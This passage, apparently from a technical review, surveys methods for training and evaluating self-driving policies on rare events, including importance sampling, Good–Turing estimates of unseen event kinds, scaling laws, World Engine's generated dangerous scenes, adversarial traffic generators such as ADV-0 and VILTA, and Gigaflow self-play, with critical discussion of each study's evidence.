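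| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about 1.6 in 10 million tests to 3.2 in 1,000. If all those crashes had carried equal weight, fewer than 10,000 tests would have been enough. Because the weights were unequal, it took about ten times as many. The weighted results matched those from natural traffic in overall crash rate, crash types and severity.

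### What reweighting cannot find

A weighted estimate is correct only relative to the traffic model behind it. If the model gives an event a natural probability of zero, the event's weight P(x)/q(x) is also zero. For example, if the model gives a falling drone zero probability, an engineer could add one to the simulator and the car could hit it without changing the estimated crash rate. More runs cannot correct this, because the missing information is about the real world.

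Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly covers two layers of a six-layer scheme for describing driving scenarios, moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Weather and temporary changes to the road are in other layers. The researchers suggest adding such layers by collecting large amounts of natural driving data, which brings back the problem of rare events missing from the data.

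Even when a traffic model includes a rare event, getting its frequency wrong can distort risk estimates. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that current traffic models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. It proposes a formula with one or two parameters that fits both common behaviour and rare deviations much better than the usual bell curve. If a simulator makes sudden braking ten times rarer than it is, importance sampling will estimate the simulator's collision rate very precisely, but that rate will be wrong. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn for this reason that simulation may underestimate risk.

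These methods therefore suit recorded rare events and new combinations that the simulator can build from its existing parts. O'Kelly and colleagues add that their search can still find dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate, although its probability estimates will then be wrong. For a developer who wants to fix failures, a list of scenarios may be more useful than knowing exactly how often they occur.

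### Estimating how much is still unseen

Statisticians can estimate how often unseen kinds of event will occur without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They estimated the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations whose kind had appeared exactly once.

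Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 recorded incidents into kinds, and 400 of those kinds appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next incident has about a 4% chance (400/10,000) of being of a kind the developer has never recorded.

If one incident is taken at random out of the collection, the chance that its kind is missing from the remaining 9,999 is 4%, because 400 of the 10,000 incidents are the only ones of their kind. The next real incident is in almost the same position relative to the whole collection, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 4%.

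The method makes no assumption about how common each kind of incident is, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that holds for any set of frequencies. With 10,000 independent incidents, there is less than a 2% chance that the true probability of meeting a new kind exceeds its expected value by 2 percentage points or more.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the world stays the same, but a single snowstorm can produce hundreds of similar incidents. If the developer moves into a new city, or drone deliveries begin, the old count is of little use for predicting what will come next. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts incidents into kinds, and it covers only how often new kinds occur, not how dangerous they are.

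One recorded example is rarely enough for a learned policy. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from kinds with no examples to kinds with fewer than some required minimum. Suppose that another 250 kinds appear twice in the invented collection. A standard extension of the formula estimates a 5% chance (2 × 250/10,000) that the next incident belongs to a kind seen once. Adding the 4% for new kinds gives 9%, so about one incident in eleven would belong to a kind with at most one example.

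### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a similar calculation to argue that developers cannot make the cars safe by collecting failures and fixing them one at a time. Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and so meets about 1,000 of them in a billion miles of testing.

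In one version of the example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Over a billion test miles, the car encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the other version, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, so the car encounters only about 1% of them in testing. Even if the engineers fix all of those, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

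A developer could not tell these two situations apart at the start from the failure rate alone, but could with the Good–Turing estimate. With 100 kinds, hardly any surprise would be the only one of its kind after a billion miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. Developers have the incident records needed for this count. If they published it, outsiders could judge the value of further miles better than they can from the mileage alone.

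Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and the 2018 slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The example also assumes that fixing one kind of failure doesn't help with the others, whereas a car that brakes for any solid object needs no separate fixes for a mattress, a ladder and a fallen drone. How heavy the tail is for a given car therefore depends partly on how well its policy generalises, and optimists and pessimists about data disagree mainly on this point.

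Koopman has since given reasons to doubt that generalisation will be enough. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which will probably not include a single million-dollar prize. He also stresses how many new combinations there are. For example, a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting at a junction, in which case the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably directing traffic at roadworks, and the car should stay where it is until the sign turns.

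### What scale has achieved

Waymo has published the most detailed public evidence that scale improves driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes on recordings from 447,000 hours of human driving in Waymo's cars. The models used 5 seconds of history to predict how up to eight road users, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds.

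The prediction error fell steadily as the researchers increased the amount of computation used in training. The curve followed a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = a · Cᵇ + L∞

Here C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation would get below. A developer with ten times as much computation would use it best by making the model about 4.3 times as large and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because driving models need more data to capture the less common ways of driving.

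They then tested whether better predictions lead to better driving. After brief further training, each model drove a simulated car through 30-second scenes in which some of the other road users reacted to it. The number of failed scenes also fell along a power law with a floor. This result is important because several comparisons between different models had found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results. When Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale of a single simple design, the two improved together.

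The study's results are weaker evidence about dangerous events than the word "failure" suggests. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scene as failed if the policy caused a collision or if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. They give only the combined count, so the improvement could consist largely of more human-like speed.

The study also doesn't isolate the value of extra driving logs, because the researchers increased model size and the number of training examples together and drew all the examples from the same collection. The models received a list of tracked road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights instead of camera images, so more data can't help them with objects that the perception system leaves out.

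The floor could come from the unpredictability of traffic, since nobody can know for certain whether a driver will turn left. Baniodeh and colleagues mention other possible causes, including the limited size of the data set and details lost in perception, and leave the question open.

More driving logs help fairly directly with recorded rare events. Waymo's search for difficult recordings kept about one mile in 3,000, so ten times as many miles should supply roughly ten times as many difficult recordings. The logs will also capture some new combinations and, occasionally, an unprecedented event. Koopman's second example shows how slowly this can reduce the set of events that remain unrecorded.

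### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that scaling up data is necessary but far too slow a way to deal with rare dangers. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) note that a model's error often falls in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, and put α at 0.1 or less. If α is 0.1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data, and reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much.

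That last figure should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on the exponent, which comes from language models. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla study, but that study's fit gave an exponent of about 0.28 for data, measured above a constant floor. With 0.28, the same reduction takes about 10¹⁴ times as much data. That multiple is smaller by a factor of 10²⁶, but no company could collect that much data either, so the conclusion still holds.

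Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also offer an explanation for slow learning. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) analyses a small artificial network for which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. Because the data show only one of the answers each time, the common examples keep pushing the network back and forth even after it has learned them perfectly. The amount of data needed to learn a rare example with probability p then grows with 1/p², as in the example of random pushes above.

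Adding a heavy tail of rare examples slows learning further, and for one particular shape of tail the exponent α is exactly 0.1. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose that shape as an illustration and did not measure it in driving data. The analysis shows that ambiguity and rarity together can make learning very slow, but it does not establish that they are the cause in real driving models, where learning from one situation carries over to similar ones far more than it does in this network.

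Mobileye's alternative is to look for failures deliberately, using an in-house system called Meteor. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which rare failures barely affect. Meteor aims at a different target:

minimise over policies: max over s of E[error on variations of s]

Here s is a scenario that someone can name, such as "motorcyclist lying in the road", and E is the average over many variations of it. Training concentrates on the scenario with the worst average. Averaging within each scenario also keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating training.

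Meteor uses a searchable index of millions of hours of driving. For each failure of the current model, a vision-language model proposes an explanation in words. In one of Mobileye's examples, the detector seems to overlook people whose legs or head are hidden. Meteor then searches the index for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the detector on the scenes it finds. If the detector's error on those scenes is clearly above average, the failure is systematic, and the scenes become training data. If the index has too few examples, a generative model makes more, for instance by showing the same scene at night or in snow.

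This addresses the cause of the curse of rarity, since it raises the share of informative examples instead of the total number. However, Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument. It presented Meteor as a proprietary advantage on the same day, and it gave no before-and-after results. World Engine, described in the next section, does compare training on generated dangers with adding more recorded driving.

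Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the long tail as huge but possible to list with tools that can name what is in it. Koopman thinks there are too many kinds of rare event to list. They disagree less than it seems, because Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) puts "black swan" events outside Meteor's intended scope, defining them as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Meteor starts from failures on scenes that Mobileye has already recorded. It can find many more pedestrians with hidden legs, but it has no failure to start from the first time a drone falls into a lane.

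## Can recorded drives be turned into dangers that never happened?

A driving log records only one course of events. Developers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, change what the other vehicles did, and train the driving policy on the result. One recorded near miss can then provide many dangerous scenes, including crashes that never happened.

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds driving logs on which a trained policy fails, rebuilds those scenes as photorealistic simulations, varies the traffic, and post-trains the policy on the new scenes. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the method on nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, and on a driver-assistance system that Huawei has put in more than a million vehicles.

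### Finding the scenes where a policy fails

Li and colleagues train a policy by imitation, then run it on its own training logs. In each recorded scene, the policy plans a path, and a simple simulator moves the car along it while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the path hits something or leaves the road, the search flags the scene.

In the earlier cut-in, a van moves in 12 metres ahead of a car that is going 5 metres per second faster. If a policy brakes as hard as the human did but two seconds late, the car hits the van and the search flags the scene. With a delay of only one second, the car just avoids the van, so the search does not flag the scene.

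In the nuPlan experiment, the policy had trained on about 50,000 scenes, and the search flagged 5,340 of them, roughly one in ten. Li and colleagues call these long-tail scenes, but the label reflects this policy's weakness as much as the rarity of the events. Huawei's model had trained on far more data and failed in a much smaller share of scenes.

### Rebuilding the scene with 3D Gaussian splatting

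The van scene must now become a simulation the policy can drive through. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians because each fades from its centre outwards like a bell curve. Each has a position, an orientation, a size along three axes, an opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle.

To produce a camera image, the program projects every Gaussian onto the image, where it becomes a blurred ellipse, and blends the ellipses from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

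c = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th Gaussian from the front and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of the pixel that the Gaussians in front leave uncovered. If a grey Gaussian with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a fully opaque white one, the pixel is 60% grey and 40% white.

The program fits the Gaussians by rendering the scene from the recorded camera positions, comparing the results with the real images, and adjusting the Gaussians to reduce the differences. Lidar measurements help the program place the Gaussians at the right distance. Vehicles and other moving objects have separate Gaussians from the roads and buildings, so an engineer can move the van without changing the street.

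The simulator can now show what the late-braking car would see from less than 3 metres behind the van, a view missing from the log. But the images get worse as the simulated car moves further from the recorded path, and Li and colleagues warn that the resulting flaws may affect what the policy learns. Video world models, which generate the images directly, might eventually produce better images far from that path.

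### Varying the traffic

A diffusion model generates the new traffic. In training, the researchers add random noise to the recorded movements of all road users, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate traffic, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, using the map and everyone's movements so far. Different starting noise produces different outcomes, so the van may cut in, hesitate or stay in its lane.

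The researchers can guide this process without retraining the model. They can fix a vehicle's end point, and the model fills in a plausible way to get there. They can also correct the vehicles' movements after each round of noise removal. World Engine does this by pushing overlapping vehicles apart, smoothing abrupt changes of speed, and pulling vehicles back towards a lane when they have strayed too far from it.

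World Engine makes variants of a dangerous scene by shifting the end points of nearby road users by up to a metre. It stages an attack by picking one of the vehicles closest to the car and giving it an end point within a metre or two of the car's own. In the cut-in, the van might then pull in 6 metres ahead instead of 12. Braking at once, as the human did, would leave a gap of less than 2 metres. The attack might also send across a different vehicle that stayed in its lane throughout the log.

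A generator designed to produce dangerous scenarios can easily produce crashes that no driver could avoid. To avoid the slower van by braking alone, the car needs a deceleration of at least 5²/(2g), where 5 is the difference in speed in metres per second and g is the gap in metres. That is about 1 metre per second squared at a gap of 12 metres, about 2 at 6 metres, and 12.5 at 1 metre. An ordinary car can't brake hard enough to reach 12.5, even on a dry road.

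Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, explain why such scenes damage training. If every action ends in the same crash, the reward is equally bad whatever the policy does, so the policy gets no information about which action is better. It can only reduce its losses by becoming more cautious in general, for example by driving slowly near every van. Mei and colleagues therefore accept a scene only if at least one possible policy could handle it:

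max over policies π of J(π, scene) ≥ δ

J is the expected total reward, and δ is a minimum safety score. Nobody can try every possible policy, so the method uses a rule-based expert driver to steer the generator towards dangerous scenes that still have a solution. It also predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and chooses scenes that match the policy's weaknesses. Together, these changes cut the number of training steps by up to 40.6%. *SaFeR* (2026) has the same goal and uses reinforcement learning on recorded data to estimate which situations still leave the car a way out.

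World Engine uses a simpler check, which rejects a generated scene if a collision is already unavoidable at the start or if a vehicle leaves the road. A scene can pass this check and still become impossible a second later. Li and colleagues generated 31,508 training frames from the 5,340 flagged scenes, about six per scene.

### Post-training close to the original policy

The policy now drives through the generated scenes and receives a reward much like the NAVSIM score, with equal weights for progress and safe time gaps. Li and colleagues found that the equal weights helped keep the policy from stopping indefinitely to avoid all risk or accelerating through near misses to gain progress. They prioritize moments when the policy failed or nearly failed.

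Training only on dangers could make the policy forget ordinary driving. World Engine counters this partly by mixing real logs into the training data. For Huawei's model, the mix was 1 million generated clips and 5 million ordinary ones. World Engine also penalises the policy for moving away from the original policy, π_ref. Training maximises the expected value of

R − λ · Σ KL(π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ))

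R is the total reward over a drive, oₜ is what the car observes at step t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose that when the van cuts in, the original policy brakes with probability 0.1 and keeps its speed with probability 0.9. Braking earns a reward of 0.8, while keeping speed causes a crash and earns nothing. A new policy that brakes with probability 0.9 has a divergence from the original of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76.

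For a single decision like this, the best compromise is to multiply the original probability of each action by e^(reward/λ), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The policy brakes 99.7% of the time with λ = 0.1 but only about 35% with λ = 0.5, because the penalty for changing the original probabilities then offsets much of the benefit.

The original policy already does well in ordinary traffic, so there is little to gain from changing it there. But under the same rule, if the original policy gives a manoeuvre zero probability, no reward can raise it. This kind of post-training can therefore only improve how the policy chooses among manoeuvres it might already have made. Self-play without human examples does not have this restriction.

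### The nuPlan results

Li and colleagues selected 288 failure-prone scenes from 12,146 test scenes that the policy had not trained on. A drive succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The other vehicles followed a rule-based model that adjusted their speed in response to the car.

| Post-training data | Success on rare scenes (%) | Ego progress on rare scenes | Closed-loop score on rare scenes | Open-loop score on common scenes |
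|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 | 85.64 |
| Rare logs, imitation only | 74.51 | 47.59 | 61.87 | 87.50 |
| Common logs | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 | 87.69 |
| Rare logs | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 | 88.51 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 | 82.61 |
| Policy's own drives through rare scenes, without generated traffic | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 | 88.53 |
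| Full World Engine | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 | 88.95 |

The full method raised success from 73.66% to 88.89%, cutting failed scenes from about 76 to 32. Post-training on logs of ordinary driving instead lowered success to 69.63%. That drop is only about 12 scenes and may be partly chance, but the extra training clearly did not solve the problem.

Post-training on recordings of rare events raised the open-loop score on rare scenes from 47.14 to 59.20 but left closed-loop success almost unchanged, at 73.35%. The policy planned better from the human driver's recorded positions without becoming better at handling the consequences of its own actions.

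The policy trained on synthetic replays, which are generated scenes that do not respond to the policy's actions, had a success rate of 87.20%, nearly as high as the full method's. But ego progress, which compares the car's progress with the human driver's, fell from 46.71 to 32.49. A car that brakes hard and stays put will get through most four-second scenes without hitting anything, so the success rate does not distinguish it from a car that handles the danger and drives on. The policy trained on replays also did worse in common scenes.

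The full method has a milder version of this trade-off. Adding generated traffic raised success from 77.96% to 88.89% but lowered ego progress from 56.74 to 47.66, so part of the gain probably came from slower driving. The full method still made slightly more progress than the base policy.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested directly for excessive caution. They rebuilt 140 recorded scenes with Gaussian splatting and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. For each scene, they also made a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. They then trained several driving models, including ReCogDrive, to copy a rule-based expert in both versions.

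When ReCogDrive was trained without the control scenes, the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress score in the control scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22 because it braked indiscriminately. Another model, LAW, avoided the pedestrian in 97% of its plans before any post-training because it hardly moved.

With the controls included, five rounds of training raised ReCogDrive's collision-free share from 39% to 77%. Most of the improvement came from slowing down before reaching the parked vehicle. Its score for braking once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. The model had mainly learned to drive defensively, which may be more useful in unfamiliar situations than reacting to one type of pedestrian.

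Luo and colleagues also tested the model in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Safe passages rose from 1 of 5 trials to 4 of 5, but a version with further closed-loop training passed safely in only 2 of 5. With so few trials, an improvement from 1 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### How much recorded driving is the method worth?

Li and colleagues also compared post-training with adding more recorded driving. They trained base policies on 12,000 to 103,000 scenes and found that performance on rare scenes improved more and more slowly as they added more. A policy trained on about 50,000 scenes and then post-trained with World Engine did better than one trained on all 103,000. This supports the argument that the share of informative examples matters more than the total number.

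It is less certain how much more data would be needed to match World Engine. The main text of *World Engine* says about 10 times as much, while a figure caption and the *World Engine* project page (2026) say 14. Both numbers come from extending a curve far beyond the data tested. Ten times 50,000 scenes is 500,000, nearly five times the largest set any of the policies trained on. Because the curve flattens, a small change in the fit could easily move the estimate from 10 to 14. The experiment itself shows that the method helped more than doubling the data did.

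The comparison also assumes that developers add logs without selecting them. A company with a large fleet could search its new recordings for difficult scenes, as Waymo does, and feed those scenes into World Engine, so the two approaches are partly complementary.

### Huawei's simulator and 200 km in Shanghai

Huawei's base model was trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities, so it was much stronger than the nuPlan policy. After post-training, Li and colleagues tested it in simulation on the computer that the production car uses.

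| Test scenes | Number of scenes | Type of failure | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at junctions | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | −13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
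| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

All six measures improved, including those for common driving, which is good evidence against forgetting. The project page includes the 45.5% reduction in its headline figures, but this is the best of the six results and applies only to cut-ins, which World Engine's attack strategy is designed to generate. The figure's reliability is hard to judge without the underlying counts, because a fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 would both be reductions of 45.5%.

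The researchers then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, covering a 65 km route of mostly fast roads twice by day and a 70 km urban route once at night. The post-trained model needed no interventions, while the base model needed one. When a vehicle in the next lane began to merge, the base model started to accelerate instead of making room, forcing the other driver to abandon the merge. In a similar encounter, the post-trained model adjusted its speed early and both vehicles continued smoothly.

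This test shows that the post-trained policy can run in a real car without obvious problems, but it is too short to show that the policy is safer. By the rule of three, 200 km without an intervention is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. If both models needed an intervention once every 200 km on average, each would complete a drive of that length without one 37% of the time.

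Li and colleagues regard these encounters as a genuine test of out-of-distribution generalisation, since no training log could contain the same events. But the events are new only in their details. A merging car is a familiar kind of event, and World Engine had generated many cut-ins for the policy to practise on.

### ADV-0 and an attacker that keeps learning

World Engine uses fixed rules to create attacks, so they do not become harder as the policy improves. In adversarial training, the traffic generator is also trained to make the policy fail, while the policy learns to withstand its attacks. In self-play, by contrast, the other vehicles have their own journeys to complete.

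*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents such a system, ADV-0. Its objective is

max over policies: min over attackers: J(policy, attacker)

where J is the policy's expected total reward. Many earlier attackers tried only to cause collisions. ADV-0's attacker tries to lower the whole reward, so it also finds ways to make the car stall at a junction or leave its path.

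Without some restriction, the attacker could win by having other cars drive in absurd ways. ADV-0 therefore ties it to a model of normal traffic. The ideal attacker chooses a movement Y with probability proportional to

P(Y) · e^(−J/τ)

P(Y) is how likely the movement is in normal traffic, and J is the reward the policy would get if that movement happened. This is the same kind of compromise as in World Engine's post-training, except that it favours movements that reduce the policy's reward. The parameter τ determines how far the attacker can depart from normal traffic.

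Suppose the van has a 90% chance of staying in its lane, a 9% chance of cutting in gently and a 1% chance of cutting in sharply, and the policy's rewards in those cases are 1, 0.6 and 0. With τ = 0.25, the attacker chooses the sharp cut-in 29% of the time and keeps the van in its lane 48% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it chooses the sharp cut-in 97% of the time. In ADV-0's experiments, an intermediate τ worked best. With τ close to zero, the attacker probably overwhelmed the policy before it could learn, and with a large τ, the attacks were too weak to expose the policy's failures.

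Training alternates between the attacker and the policy. The attacker proposes several movements for a nearby vehicle, and the system estimates how much each would hurt the policy by comparing it with paths the policy has recently driven, which avoids running a full simulation for every proposal. When the developers checked pairs of proposals against full simulations, the estimate picked the more harmful one 80% of the time. The attacker then learns to propose the more harmful movements more often, and the policy trains against the updated attacker.

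The developers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The table gives the average crash rates, and its last column averages the results across five kinds of test traffic. CAT is an earlier adversarial method from 2023.

| Policy trained with | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | ADV-0's attacks | Average of five tests |
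|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Hand-designed attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

The policies trained with ADV-0 did better than those trained with CAT, even against CAT's own attacks, so they had learned more than how to handle one opponent. They also crashed less in recorded traffic and completed more of their routes. In dangerous and unusual scenes from real logs, with traffic that reacted to the car, they had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for policies trained only on recorded traffic.

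These policies still drive poorly. Crashing in 16% of recorded scenes would be unacceptable on a road, and a poor policy may be easier to improve than a good one. The policies also received no realistic camera images, and the developers describe extending the method to camera input as a difficult open problem.

ADV-0 also comes with a mathematical guarantee. It states that the policy's expected reward in the real world is at least its reward under attack minus

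(γ · V · √2 / (1 − γ)) · √KL

V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and KL measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from the normal traffic model. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of √KL is about 140 times V. The guarantee is then useful only if KL is below about 0.00005, which means the attacker can barely depart from normal traffic. The proof also assumes that the normal traffic model closely matches real traffic, including its rare events. As with importance sampling, if that model gives an event zero probability, the attacker never produces it.

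### VILTA and a language model as the attacker

A general-purpose model might devise attacks that a generator trained only on traffic would miss. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's vision-language model. Their program picks the vehicle closest to the car and chooses a dangerous manoeuvre for it based on its position. For example, a vehicle directly ahead brakes suddenly, and one in the next lane cuts in.

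A simple formula first predicts the vehicle's normal path. Gemini then uses a top-down view of the scene to edit that path and make it more dangerous. The program smooths the edited path and has a controller drive it, so that the vehicle cannot make physically impossible movements. When Chen and colleagues instead asked Gemini to write paths from scratch, the paths were varied but came no closer to the car than normal traffic did.

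Chen and colleagues trained the policy in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested it in three. Averaged over the towns, it crashed in 34% of drives under attack, compared with 57% for CAT and 48% for VLM-RL, a method without an attacker. However, the test attacks came from the same editor that VILTA had trained with, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

In normal traffic, VILTA crashed in fewer drives than CAT (21% versus 29%) but had more collisions per kilometre (about 4.8 versus 1.6). Nearly all of that difference came from one town where VILTA had not trained. Each result is an average of only three training runs, some of which differed widely.

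The experiment also shows that too many attacks can do harm. The main version faced one attack for every two normal scenes. When Chen and colleagues reduced this to one in eight, the crash rate in the training town fell from 50% to 30% under attack and from 27% to 23% in normal traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found no sign that a well-designed attacker damages ordinary driving. On average, its policy completed 77% of the route in recorded traffic, compared with 67% for CAT, and had a similar collision rate.

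Gemini's general knowledge has only a small role in VILTA. A fixed rule first chooses a manoeuvre from a list of familiar traffic dangers, such as sudden braking, cut-ins and U-turns, and Gemini then shapes the path of one vehicle. A later section covers models that use such knowledge to drive.

### Which grades of novelty these methods reach

Generating dangerous scenarios is well suited to rare events that have been recorded at least once. A developer with one recording of a dangerous cut-in can produce many versions of it, and the nuPlan and Huawei results both suggest that training on them helps.

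These methods can produce only some new combinations. World Engine can create conflicts that no log contains, but only by changing how recorded kinds of road user move. It would not create a scene in which a police car blocks a roundabout exit and traffic is led round the wrong way unless the logs contained something similar. Luo and colleagues' approach could build that scene by inserting the missing objects, but someone would first have to think of it and specify what a good driver should do.

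None of the tests includes a new kind of event. World Engine's 288 nuPlan test scenes come from the same collection of logs as its training scenes and involve junctions, traffic lights, stop signs and encounters with other vehicles. Huawei's tests involve similar situations. ADV-0 is tested against attackers it was not trained against, but they all control ordinary vehicles on ordinary roads. The pedestrians in Luo and colleagues' tests do not appear in the original logs, but the models are trained on the same type of scene before the test. A stricter experiment would remove every cut-in from both the logs and the generated scenes, then test the policy on cut-ins.

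Li and colleagues acknowledge that World Engine can find only the failures that occur in existing logs. It cannot discover or rebuild a kind of event that nobody has recorded, such as an unusual road layout or an entirely new behaviour by another road user. They suggest that generating scenes by rules or searching a model's internal representation of traffic might extend the method, but they have not tried either. If no drone has ever fallen in front of a recording car, for example, World Engine has no scene to flag and no images to build one from, and its traffic model has learned only how road users move.

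## Can a car learn to drive without human examples?

Self-play needs no recorded driving, whereas World Engine can build only on scenes that a car has recorded. A simulator fills a map with vehicles, all or most of them driven by copies of one policy, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning from their interactions. In simulation, policies trained this way have outperformed ones that learned from human driving. They also encounter conflicts that appear in no driving log, but only with the objects and rules that engineers have put into the simulator.

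### How copies of one policy create traffic

At the start of a training episode, the simulator places vehicles at random points on a map and gives each a destination. Several times a second, the shared policy receives a description of each vehicle's surroundings and picks that vehicle's action. The simulator moves all the vehicles and scores each one separately. The training program then uses their combined experience to adjust the policy, and the next round begins.

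An untrained policy acts at random, so the first vehicles soon crash or leave the road. As the policy improves, so does the surrounding traffic, and most conflicts then arise because vehicles try to use the same piece of road. In the earlier cut-in, for example, the van might move over because its exit is close. The policy drives both vehicles, so it learns when a gap is big enough to enter and what to do when another vehicle enters one that is too small. It also trains on the results of its own mistakes, so it practises driving from the off-course positions where the errors of a policy trained by imitation compound.

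If every copy of the policy behaved identically, the policy would learn to drive only among cars that behave as it does. Developers counter this with domain randomisation, varying the simulator so widely that the real world resembles one more variation. They vary the size and handling of the vehicles, the traffic lights, and the weights in the reward.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

A team at Apple describes the best-known self-play system for driving, Gigaflow, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, on eight graphics processors. The vehicles drive on eight synthetic maps, which the researchers stretched, sheared and mirrored to make 128 versions. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, equal to 9,500 years of driving. At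 the reported cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

Gigaflow is fast because it leaves out almost everything a camera would see. It represents each vehicle as a rectangle and gives the policy numbers describing nearby vehicles, lanes, road edges and traffic lights, but not the other vehicles' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

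The main parts of the reward are these:

| Event | Points | Random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | None |
| Collision | −(a + 0.1 × speed in metres per second) | a between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −b | b between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −c | c between 0 and 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | −d per limit exceeded, at every step | d between 0 and 0.1 |

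Smaller terms encourage the policy to stay in the middle of its lane, follow the lane's direction, keep moving and avoid reversing.

The simulator draws the weights separately for each vehicle. A vehicle loses 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second if a is 3, but only 1 point, the value of one waypoint, if a is 0. Some simulated drivers are therefore reckless, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not those of the others, so it has to handle any kind of driver nearby. After training, a developer can get a cautious driver by choosing suitable weights.

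Gigaflow adds further surprises. Up to 5% of vehicles sometimes fail to see the others, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. All traffic lights are off in a fifth of the episodes, and their timing is random in the rest.

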